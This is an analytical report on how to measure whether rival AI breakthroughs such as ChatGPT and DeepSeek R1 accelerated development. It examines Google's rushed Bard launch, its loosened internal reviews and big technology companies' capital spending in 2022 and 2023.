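# Measuring whether rival breakthroughs accelerated AI development

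## What would count as acceleration, and how it can be measured

A rival breakthrough is a competitor's release that other AI developers treat as a sudden advance, whether or not it departed from the existing trend. Such releases tend to prompt urgent memos and public promises, and commentators then conclude that the race to build more capable systems has sped up. Testing that conclusion requires records of when companies released models, what they spent on data centers, how many chips they ordered, whom they hired and how long they let evaluators test a model before launch. It also requires an estimate of what they would have done without the rival's release.

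On 30 November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a program that learns to read, write and converse from enormous amounts of text. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) reports that it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history. OpenAI had spent seven years on the underlying work and had released a predecessor, GPT-3, in 2020, so rivals with their own language models were alarmed mainly by the size of ChatGPT's audience. The other main episode began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance on par with OpenAI's o1 and let anyone download, change and sell the model free of charge. R1's price for online use was a further shock. VentureBeat's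 *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* put o1 at $60 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and R1 at $2.19, about a twenty-seventh as much. American developers had to consider how short their lead was and how long customers would keep paying for it.

### Five meanings of "acceleration"

People who say a release accelerated AI may mean any of five things, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

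The least demanding standard for acceleration is that leaders made alarmed statements, such as an internal memo declaring an emergency or a chief executive's promise to ship sooner. These statements may well be sincere, but leaders can easily make them to rally staff or reassure shareholders without changing the schedule.

Pull-forward means doing something earlier than planned, without adding to the total done. If a model is finished and waiting for its launch, managers can move the launch up by two weeks without taking engineers off other work. Users get the model two weeks sooner, but that is the only gain unless its successor also comes sooner.

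Reallocation means moving money, chips or staff from one use to another within a given total. If a company moves 200 engineers from its mapping product to a chatbot, the chatbot will probably improve faster, but the mapping product loses their work. There is a net increase only when total spending or effort rises above what the company would otherwise have committed.

Even a net increase in spending may not accelerate capability growth, that is, make the models themselves improve sooner than they otherwise would have. The extra money may go to serving more users, repeating work the rival has already done, or paying higher prices for chips when factories cannot make more of them. Capability growth can also accelerate without the other changes. DeepSeek published a technical report along with R1, and a competitor that learned a better training method from it could have improved its models faster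 on the same budget.

### The counterfactual and four ways to estimate it

For any of these quantities, the effect of a rival's release is a difference:

effect = observed outcome − counterfactual outcome

The counterfactual is what the developer would have done had the rival's release not happened. Last year's figure is a poor estimate of it because almost everything in the industry was already growing. *Data Insights*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold rises roughly 26% each quarter when nothing unusual happens, so a simple before-and-after comparison would appear to show a large effect for any event, whatever its date.

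The counterfactual also has to include whatever would have replaced the release. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company might have launched a popular chatbot within a year or so. In that case, part of ChatGPT's effect was to bring forward a reaction that would have happened anyway.

The most direct way to estimate what a company would have done without a rival's release is to find a plan from before the release, such as a roadmap, building permit, contract or interview that gives a date or a sum. If a company told investors in October that a model would ship in March and it shipped in February, the estimated effect is one month. A plan that surfaces only after the release is much weaker evidence, because the company may like to present an old plan as a swift response. Even plans published beforehand can slip. Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated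 for 2026* that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could come late. Plans also change after construction begins, as Epoch AI pointed out in *OpenAI Stargate* when OpenAI withdrew from an expansion of its data center site at Abilene. If a company usually runs three months late and delivers on time after a rival's release, the measured effect is zero, even though the release could have accelerated the work by three months.

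Acceleration can also be estimated from revisions to company guidance, the forecasts of spending or results that many companies publish and update every quarter. Guidance already includes the growth that managers expected, so a revision reflects what was new to them. Event studies use the same logic when they compare an outcome just before and just after a dated event with what people expected. But managers learn many new things in a quarter, and some set their guidance low on purpose. In August 2026 NVIDIA, the leading supplier of AI chips, forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 2%. It then reported $115.8 billion, which was 7% above the midpoint and $5.6 billion above the top of the range. An analyst studying a model release in that quarter could easily have credited it with the whole surplus. It would be fairer to compare the surplus with the margin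 by which NVIDIA usually beats its own forecasts.

Where there is neither a plan nor a forecast, analysts can look for a break in a trend. They fit a line to the observations from before the release, extend it, and measure how far the later observations depart from it. Alternatively, they can estimate from the data when growth changed, as Epoch AI did when it fitted breakpoints to OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents. Companies report most of the relevant figures quarterly, so two years of data contain only eight points, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the line. A confounder, meaning another event or trend that could have produced the same change, can also mislead analysts. In early December 2026 TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks* relayed a Nikkei Asia report that NVIDIA had told its manufacturing partners to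 stop shipping servers. If a striking model had come out in the same two weeks, the shipment figures would have made it look as though the model had reduced demand for chips. Epoch AI's series has a surge in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, but analysts cannot tell from timing alone how much of that surge ChatGPT caused.

Difference-in-differences tries to remove such shared influences by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group:

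effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

If spending rises by 30% at companies that compete with the new model and by 22% at companies that do not, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if spending in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and few large technology companies are unaffected by an AI breakthrough. News about one company can also affect others. Bordeman, Kannan and Pinheiro (2018), in *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices*, studied how mass-layoff announcements affected the share prices of the announcing firms' rivals, and concluded that investors treat them as news about the whole industry. If a breakthrough also raises spending in the comparison group, the estimate will be too low.

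A shortage can instead make the estimate too high. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that production of NVIDIA's chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand the next year. Suppose that in such a market the exposed companies outbid the others for 10,000 chips. The exposed group then has 10,000 more chips and the other group has 10,000 fewer, so the formula gives an effect of 20,000 chips even though the industry as a whole has gained none.

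### How soon each indicator can respond

Lead time, the delay between ordering something and being able to use it, limits how quickly an indicator can change after a rival's breakthrough. Once a model is ready, a company can change its release date within days. OpenAI launched o3-mini eleven days after R1, but the timing alone doesn't show that R1 affected the date. Managers can reassign staff within weeks, though recruiting from outside usually takes longer.

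New orders for AI chips take months to fill. In November 2026, new orders for NVIDIA's B300, one of its most powerful AI chips, faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks, and orders for the GB300, which comes as a complete rack, faced waits of 14 to 26 weeks, according to Taiwanese supply-chain figures relayed in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). Most orders from the previous two quarters were not due until the second or third quarter of 2027, while older orders stayed largely on schedule. Rushing saves only a few weeks at the end of the chain. NVIDIA's operations chief, Deb Shoquist, said the company can cut the step from finished chip to shipped system from five weeks to two when it needs to (金融界, *英伟达高管：芯片从出厂至系统出货周期可由五周缩至两周 正围绕CPO技术构建新的供应链*, 2026). Adding factory capacity takes much longer. Under an agreement that NVIDIA announced in November 2026 with Kinsus, a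 Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which chips sit, production starts in the second half of 2027 and the added capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

A large data center takes one to three years to build, sometimes more. Epoch AI's records show a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, as GlobeSt reported in *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives under two years for the largest sites. Colossus was an exception. Elon Musk's company xAI had it running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, after being told it would take 24 months. xAI used a former Electrolux factory rather than starting from empty land, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

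Waiting for electricity can delay a site longer than construction does. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, according to a survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* (Electrical Contractor) reports that connecting a site takes four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Because lead times change, anyone studying 2023 needs figures from that year.

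The dates are also imprecise. Epoch AI infers them from satellite images and permits, and by default it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Such records will seldom show that a data center opened a month early.

These delays give a rough test of whether an event caused a company's spending. If the spending comes sooner after the event than the lead time allows, the company probably committed the money beforehand. The first quarter of 2025 ended ten weeks after R1 came out, and the shortest current wait for a GB300 is fourteen weeks. If waits in early 2025 were roughly similar, companies ordered most of the servers they received that quarter before they had heard of R1. Buyers commit far ahead. In November 2025, NVIDIA's executives told investors they had "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months,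 according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025).

The test includes the word "probably" because a company can get computing power without waiting in the queue. It can rent existing servers, pay to take over another buyer's place, or convert an old factory, as xAI did. The first two give the company more computing power mostly by leaving others with less.

Orders and lease commitments change before capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, servers and chips. A company signs an order in one quarter and records most of the spending when the equipment arrives, perhaps two or three quarters later. The gap is longer for data centers because the computing hardware, the most expensive part, is installed last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server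 power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A tenant who leases a data center still under construction commits to years of payments at signing, well before the first is due.

Suppliers commit early as well. NVIDIA's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company was ordering ahead partly "to secure long lead-time components" (commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha). A year later its commitments were $390 billion, compared with quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The oil company Chevron ordered seven gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity from them, according to Global Data Center Hub. If Microsoft had signed in the week after a rival's release, the deal would have looked like a reaction, even though Chevron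 had ordered the turbines roughly two years earlier.

Orders respond early but are weaker evidence than deliveries, because buyers who expect rationing may order more than they need and cancel later. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) attributes the industry's successive shortages to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in demand grow larger as they pass back along the supply chain. During the 2023 chip shortage, the rent for an NVIDIA H100 chip rose above $9 an hour. Rents can jump within days, but the supply of chips cannot grow that quickly, so the increase is good evidence that people wanted more computing power but poor evidence that the industry as a whole got it.

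### An invented example

Suppose a rival releases a striking model on 1 February. A company that had scheduled its next model for 15 March ships it on 1 March. At the end of the year it reports capital expenditure of $23.69 billion, up from $20.60 billion the year before. Its budget from the previous November had set aside $23.00 billion.

| Comparison | Difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Spending against last year | +$3.09 billion | +15% |
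| Spending against the November budget | +$0.69 billion | +3% |
| Release date against the schedule | 14 days earlier | – |

The company rushed out a model and raised spending by 15%, but $2.40 billion of the $3.09 billion increase, or 78%, was in the budget before the rival's model was public. If the budget is the counterfactual, the rival's release accounts for at most $0.69 billion. If the company has typically overspent its budgets by 2%, expected spending was $23.46 billion, which leaves only $0.23 billion to explain. If chips take 26 weeks to arrive, servers ordered on the day of the rival's release would arrive at the start of August, so overspending on servers in the spring had some other cause.

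The following year's spending also matters. If it falls $0.69 billion short of the company's earlier plan, the servers merely arrived in December instead of January, which is pull-forward. Similarly, if the model's successor was due in September and appears in September, the rival's release gave users a one-time gain of two weeks. If engineers left another product to meet the March date, the delay to that product should also be counted.

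### A precedent from drug research

Economists had tried to measure this kind of reaction in the drug industry decades earlier. In theory, when the winner takes everything, each firm must speed up whenever a competitor does, and all of them overspend on research. A common textbook example was two drug companies racing for a patent. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested the theory against confidential internal records from ten large drug companies, covering more than 17 years. The records covered individual research programs, such as the search for one class of blood-pressure drug, so Cockburn and Henderson could compare companies working on the same thing.

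Iain Cockburn explained the method in a 1996 talk that Sussex and Marchant (1999) printed in *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. The analysis covered ten companies, five American and five European, that accounted for about a quarter of the world's drug research spending. It tested whether a company's investment in a program rose with its competitors' investment, while allowing for demand and for new scientific findings that would have led all the companies to invest at the same time. To date those findings, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and used their publication dates.

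A company's spending on a program the year before was almost the only thing that predicted its investment in that program. Investment was only weakly correlated across companies, and Cockburn and Henderson report that this correlation disappeared when they added measures of technological opportunity. They also found no correlation in year-to-year changes or in the "news" in investment (roughly, its unexpected part), where a reaction should be easiest to see. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, so competitors' success did not leave it with less to discover.

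Cockburn and Henderson's sample of ten companies was small, and their data covered drug discovery but not development. A more serious problem is that companies can be rivals without visibly reacting to each other. A company that starts behind an equally capable rival may rationally give up, and if enough companies do that, their budgets will show no correlation even though each is watching the others closely. Cockburn and Henderson therefore claimed only that the extreme versions of the race model describe the drug industry badly.

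There are reasons to expect more reaction to rivals in AI. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology. Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2019), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, found that companies' use of their rivals' disclosures predicts how, and how much, they later invest. They also found that investment opportunities drive this reading, so a company that already plans to spend may look up its rivals first. The harder problem is separating the effect of competition from the effect of new science. The drug study treated highly cited papers and competitors' budgets as separate variables, so the economists could hold one fixed while examining the other, but DeepSeek released a competing product and a paper on how to build one on the same day.

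## Google's response to ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is probably the best-known case of a company hurrying because of a rival. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The record is unusually full because journalists obtained memos and messages from those months, and Google executives later testified under oath in an antitrust trial. But it contains much more about how soon Google released a product than about whether its research moved faster.

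| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| December 2022 | Google managers declare a "code red" | 31 at most |
| 4 January 2023 | First report in the search press that Microsoft will add ChatGPT features to Bing | 35 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, for selected testers | 68 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents the new Bing | 69 |
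| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public | 111 |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind | 141 |
| 6 December 2023 | Google releases the first Gemini models | 371 |

### The chatbot Google already had

Google had announced a conversational language model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in 2021. In the Hard Fork podcast interview *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Pichai said the work grew out of Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, after engineers ran into the limits of its older technology. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses. According to PPC Land, in May 2022 the company unveiled AI Test Kitchen, an app that would later let outsiders try a version of LaMDA. That summer LaMDA drew wide attention when a Google engineer, Blake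 Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient.

Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, said in an interview that Google did not want people to be able to mass-produce text without any controls, "not at this stage" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). This is the best evidence of Google's intentions about a wide release, because Ghahramani could not have been reacting to ChatGPT. It makes an unrestricted launch that winter unlikely, but it gives no date for a later one and doesn't rule out a restricted one.

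Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad. Google was not planning around OpenAI in particular, either. When an interviewer asked Pichai in September 2022 who Google's competitors were, he named large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and TikTok, but not OpenAI.

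### From the code red to Bard

Grant and Metz of The New York Times first reported a "code red" at Google in December 2022. Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had moved teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to new AI prototypes and products, and planned to keep them there until its conference in May.

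ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* repeated The New York Times' statement in January that Pichai had declared the code red. In March, Pichai told Hard Fork that he had not issued one, though he was asking teams to move with urgency and other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) then attributed it to "someone in management". Who declared the code red matters little for measuring acceleration, since Pichai confirmed the urgency and the reassignments were real.

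Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also became more involved. They had left their daily roles in 2019, but in December 2022 they held several meetings with executives, reviewed the AI product strategy and approved plans, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Grant (2023), in *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, reported more than 20 AI projects in the works. That figure cannot measure ChatGPT's effect without a count from before November, because some of the projects may already have been under way. Pichai played down the founders' return, saying that both were active board members and that Brin had been spending time with the engineers "for a while now".

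By the end of January, Google had asked one AI team in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. On Thursday 2 February, Pichai told investors that Google would release its latest AI technology "very soon". That same day, Microsoft invited journalists to a briefing on Tuesday 7 February. Google announced Bard the day before the briefing. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Google would release Bard first to "trusted testers" and then to the public within weeks.

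Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*, an opinion piece, takes these dates as proof that Google rushed to upstage Microsoft. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, rejected that conclusion when a government lawyer put it to her at the antitrust trial (Bloomberg Law, *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft*, 2023). In March, Pichai had given staff a different reason for the timing. He said that Google had decided to use outside testers, that "things could leak", and that the company wanted to present Bard in its own words first (Elias, *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, 2023).

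Pichai's reason explains why Google announced Bard before it was ready, but not why it chose that Monday. Microsoft's event probably determined the date. However, Google moved only the announcement, and the public could not use Bard for another six weeks. The haste was still expensive. Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in its first public demonstration, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value.

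### How much sooner Bard came out

Pichai has estimated what Google would have done without ChatGPT. At a conference in October 2025, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV. He added that the product still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google at the time.

If "a few months" means three to six months after ChatGPT's release, Google would have launched between the end of February and the end of May 2023 even without ChatGPT. It opened Bard on 21 March, so ChatGPT brought the launch forward by about ten weeks at most, and possibly not at all. On this reading, Google mainly lowered its quality standard for release.

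However, Pichai made the estimate nearly three years later, and he had an interest in showing that Google had been close behind. His memory of the period is also imprecise. In April 2026 he placed ChatGPT's launch in the week of Thanksgiving, but it came out the week after. That one-week error matters because it is a tenth of the largest effect his account allows.

As another rough comparison, Google released Bard seven weeks early if it would otherwise have held its chatbot for the conference on 10 May. But the only link between the conference and a chatbot launch is the period the reassignments covered, and Google made those reassignments in response to ChatGPT.

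*Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified at the company's antitrust trial that it had been "gradually developing" the technology out of public view because of concerns about factual errors and toxic output. The Justice Department argued that Google had held the technology back to protect its search monopoly, and cited the speed of the later launch as evidence. Both sides were trying to win the case, but they agreed that Google had most of the technology before it felt any pressure to release it.

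Raghavan and the government disagreed about why Google waited to launch, and the size of ChatGPT's effect depends on who was right. If Google was waiting for better quality, it would have launched once the errors were tolerable, perhaps within months. If it was protecting its advertising, it had no reason to launch until a competitor forced it to, which could have taken years. Neither Raghavan's reported testimony nor the government's argument includes a planned launch date that would settle the question.

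Google also changed its main products more slowly than the talk of an emergency suggested. The Decoder, relaying Bloomberg, reported an order to add generative AI within months to every major Google service with more than a billion users. Google announced features for YouTube, Docs and Slides in March 2023. In search, the business ChatGPT supposedly endangered, generative answers were still an optional trial in the United States, India and Japan that October. AI Overviews, the summaries that now appear above ordinary search results, launched in May 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT. Using the order to measure Google's response would therefore have overestimated the change.

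### Shorter reviews and staff warnings

The clearest figures on working speed come from The Information, which reported that managers urged the Bard team to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week, a reduction of more than 90%. But these examples come from people who worked on the team, and they compare Bard with other parts of Google rather than with LaMDA before ChatGPT. They also describe small additions to a product, and faster legal review doesn't shorten the months it takes to train a new language model.

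A shorter review isn't necessarily weaker, because documents may spend most of a long review waiting to be read. Pichai defended Google's fast track, the "green lane", on those grounds. He told Hard Fork that many teams moving at once create bottlenecks in a large company, and that Google's commitment to safety and privacy was unwavering. Part of the gain in speed may have come from removing obstacles. One former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers had trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models and often tried out ideas on other companies' models first.

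There is also evidence that Google lowered its standards for releasing AI products. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, instead of 99%, on "fairness", meaning the reduction of bias.

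One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving tips could cause serious injury or death. In February nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that asked Google not to launch Bard. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

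Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees believed that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee makes a more serious allegation, that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses. Google dismissed this as one person's inaccurate account. The Bloomberg report, which has broader sourcing, claims that she overruled the evaluation.

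ChatGPT's release cannot explain all of the weakness in Google's ethics reviews. Two employees told Bloomberg that these reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, and more than a dozen traced the decline of ethics work to Google's removal of its ethical AI team's leaders, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. The lower fairness score is much easier to attribute to ChatGPT, because Gennai proposed it within weeks of the release and cited the pace of launches.

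Google still showed some caution. Bard ran on a small, efficient version of LaMDA, although Google had more capable models. Pichai said he did not want to release those until the company could handle them well. He compared launching Bard to entering "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

### Microsoft's plans and the timing of ChatGPT

Google also faced a competing product from Microsoft that winter. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and was working on a new version of its search engine, Bing, before ChatGPT became a success. The version it presented in February ran on GPT-4, a more advanced model than the one behind ChatGPT. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, Microsoft would probably still have launched an AI search engine in 2023, and Google's managers might have declared their emergency then.

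If Microsoft would have launched the new Bing on the same date even without ChatGPT's release, then ChatGPT brought Google's alarm forward by about two months, from February 2023 to December 2022. But Microsoft may have launched earlier because of ChatGPT's popularity, and the new Bing might have worried Google less if millions of people had not already been using a chatbot. Even in February 2023, Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, thought ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate and too expensive to produce for Bing to seriously threaten Google's search business.

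The Justice Department put more weight on Microsoft, arguing that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public, and then declared a code red. The dates don't fit this account well, because the code red came in December, before Search Engine Land first reported the plans for Bing on 4 January and before Microsoft extended its partnership with OpenAI later that month. ChatGPT better explains the code red and the reassigned teams, though Microsoft better explains why Google announced Bard on the day it did. An event study from 30 November to March would attribute the timing of the announcement to ChatGPT too.

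OpenAI reportedly hurried to release ChatGPT because its leaders feared that another company would release a chatbot first. If so, the launch that alarmed Google was itself partly a response to expected competition, and it makes little sense to say that one release started the race.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that ChatGPT's popularity gave Google new information. Pichai said he had followed OpenAI's earlier models and knew how good its staff were, so its technical progress had not surprised him. He was surprised by how warmly users received ChatGPT, and thought OpenAI might have been too. Google had studied where such models went wrong and expected people to mind the errors more than they did. It would have learned the same thing from any other popular chatbot, though perhaps later.

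### Reassigned staff, Google DeepMind and Gemini

In Google's case, the strongest evidence is for acceleration in the sense of reallocation. The company moved existing teams to AI products, and the Bard team grew to several hundred people by the autumn of 2023. There is also good evidence that Google released a chatbot sooner than it otherwise would have, though perhaps only by weeks. A net increase in effort is harder to establish from staffing, because Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, including at least three on the responsible AI team. Capital spending in 2023 needs to be examined separately.

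Moving staff to one project takes them away from others, and the effects at Google may have shown up years later. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), an employee who worked on model training at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says that Google did not prioritize agentic coding (AI that carries out programming tasks over many steps) while it raced to defend search from ChatGPT. This is one person's explanation, but a count of chatbot launches would miss this kind of loss. The chatbot itself, which Google renamed from Bard to Gemini, had 900 million regular users by May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

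Bard's launch is poor evidence of faster research. Bard ran on a reduced version of a model Google had announced two years earlier. Within days, Pichai promised an upgrade to PaLM, another model Google already had. The company gave the public access to existing capabilities sooner. Pichai said that feedback was one reason to release Bard, so early users may have helped improve later models, but that effect would have come after the launch.

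The merger of April 2023 is more likely to have affected research. Google combined Google Brain, its in-house AI research group, with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. Pichai said the merger would speed up progress. At first, it was another reallocation, since it added no researchers or chips. It could still have produced better models sooner if the groups stopped duplicating work and pooled their computing power for one large model. Google DeepMind released the first version of that model, Gemini, in December 2023.

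It is uncertain whether Gemini came sooner than it would have without ChatGPT. Google was already training large language models and would surely have built a successor to PaLM. A year is long enough to reorganize staff and train a model, but chips take so long to arrive that Google had probably ordered much of the hardware before ChatGPT came out. Pichai told the Cheeky Pint podcast in 2026 that Google built Gemini from the start to handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and accepted a higher initial cost to do so. That choice doesn't look like simple haste, since a company that cared only about catching up quickly might have begun with text alone.

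Estimating how much ChatGPT sped up Gemini would require a schedule from before November 2022 for PaLM's successor, or evidence that Google was already planning to merge the laboratories. Pichai's "few months" refers to the launch of a chatbot, so it cannot substitute for either. It is reasonable to think that the merger saved some time, and that ChatGPT made the merger more likely or brought it forward, but the evidence does not show whether Gemini arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, or by how much. The link to ChatGPT is weaker still for later models. By Pichai's account, outsiders began to recognize Google as a frontier developer with Gemini 2.5, in 2025, and by then the company had had other reasons to improve its models for more than two years.

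## Capital spending and chip orders in 2023

Google's emergency changed staffing and launch dates within weeks, but the largest technology companies' spending on data centers, servers and chips fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. That spending should have risen if ChatGPT had also set off a rush to build. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the combined capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) at $159 billion in 2022, $154 billion in 2023 and $241 billion in 2024. Yet sales of AI chips rose sharply in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

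### What the totals include

The combined spending reported by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, is within 1% of Vanguard's totals for 2022 and 2023. Their figures cover warehouses, offices and delivery vehicles as well as servers. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*, an annual review of cloud companies' spending, estimates that cloud infrastructure accounted for only about $80 billion of the $127 billion that Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent in 2023.

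Published totals differ partly because some include Oracle, but mostly because companies treat leases differently. A finance lease works much like buying a building on credit, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft counts the full value of a new finance lease as capital expenditure, Meta counts only the principal it repays, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. If each company signed a ten-year finance lease worth $1 billion, Microsoft's capital expenditure would rise by $1 billion when the lease began, Meta's by perhaps $0.1 billion a year, and Alphabet's not at all.

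Accounting changes can also alter reported capital spending. BTW Media reports that Microsoft extended the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, which means some future leases will count as operating leases instead of finance leases. This lowered its expected capital expenditure for 2026 from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion, although it planned to invest just as much.

Each company's figures below use the same definition of capital spending in both years, which matters most when comparing 2022 with 2023. The figures include new finance leases for Amazon and Microsoft, finance-lease repayments for Meta, and no leases for Alphabet, which had few finance leases at the time.

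Epoch AI built a more uniform measure from regulatory filings. It adds cash purchases and new finance leases at the four companies and Oracle, and leaves out operating leases. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses it to show that their spending has grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But spending was weak in 2023, so starting there makes growth look faster. In Vanguard's series, spending grew 56% from 2023 to 2024, but only 23% a year from 2022 to 2024.

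### Company by company

| Company | 2022 ($ billion) | 2023 ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | +12.8 | +45 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | +0.8 | +2 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | −3.9 | −12 |
| Amazon | 67.1 | 53.7 | −13.4 | −20 |
| Total | 159.0 | 155.3 | −3.7 | −2 |

Only Microsoft's spending rose sharply. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and ran OpenAI's models in its own data centers, so ChatGPT was not a rival's breakthrough for it. Its capital expenditure had been 13–14% of revenue for years, then rose by about four percentage points. From that increase, Platformonomics estimates that AI added about $9 billion to Microsoft's spending in 2023. The estimate assumes that the old ratio would have continued. It excludes the billions of dollars Microsoft was paying to rent AI chips from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and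 Lambda Labs, because rent counts as an operating expense.

Amazon's cut was larger than Microsoft's increase, but most of the cut was unrelated to AI. During the pandemic, Amazon had doubled its warehouse network and built a delivery operation on the scale of UPS. Its capital expenditure reached $73.7 billion in 2021, then fell by 9% in 2022 and 20% in 2023. Spending on its cloud business, AWS, fell by about $2.8 billion in 2023, so roughly $10.7 billion of the cut came from the rest of the company. Excluding Amazon's non-cloud spending from both years, the four companies' total rises by about 6% instead of falling.

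The fall in capital spending at AWS is harder to explain. It was AWS's first, and it came while Amazon was talking constantly about generative AI. Platformonomics argues that AWS had built more ordinary capacity than its slowing growth required. It also argues that Amazon had fallen out with NVIDIA and, for a cloud company of its size, received few H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023.

Alphabet's 2% increase is surprising given its code red, but the company had reasons unrelated to AI to keep spending flat. It had extended the accounting life of its servers from four years to six, was trying to get more work out of its existing machines, and had put off a large server replacement that Platformonomics had expected in 2022. Spending did pick up during the year, with more than a third of it in the last quarter.

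Alphabet was also adding AI chips quickly within that flat total. Google designs its own, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's chip sales data, the computing power of the TPUs delivered each quarter grew by a factor of about 3.4 between the first and last quarters of 2023. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, the year's TPUs cost about $2.9 billion, or 9% of Alphabet's capital expenditure, so the company could more than triple its quarterly purchases of AI computing power without much effect on its total spending.

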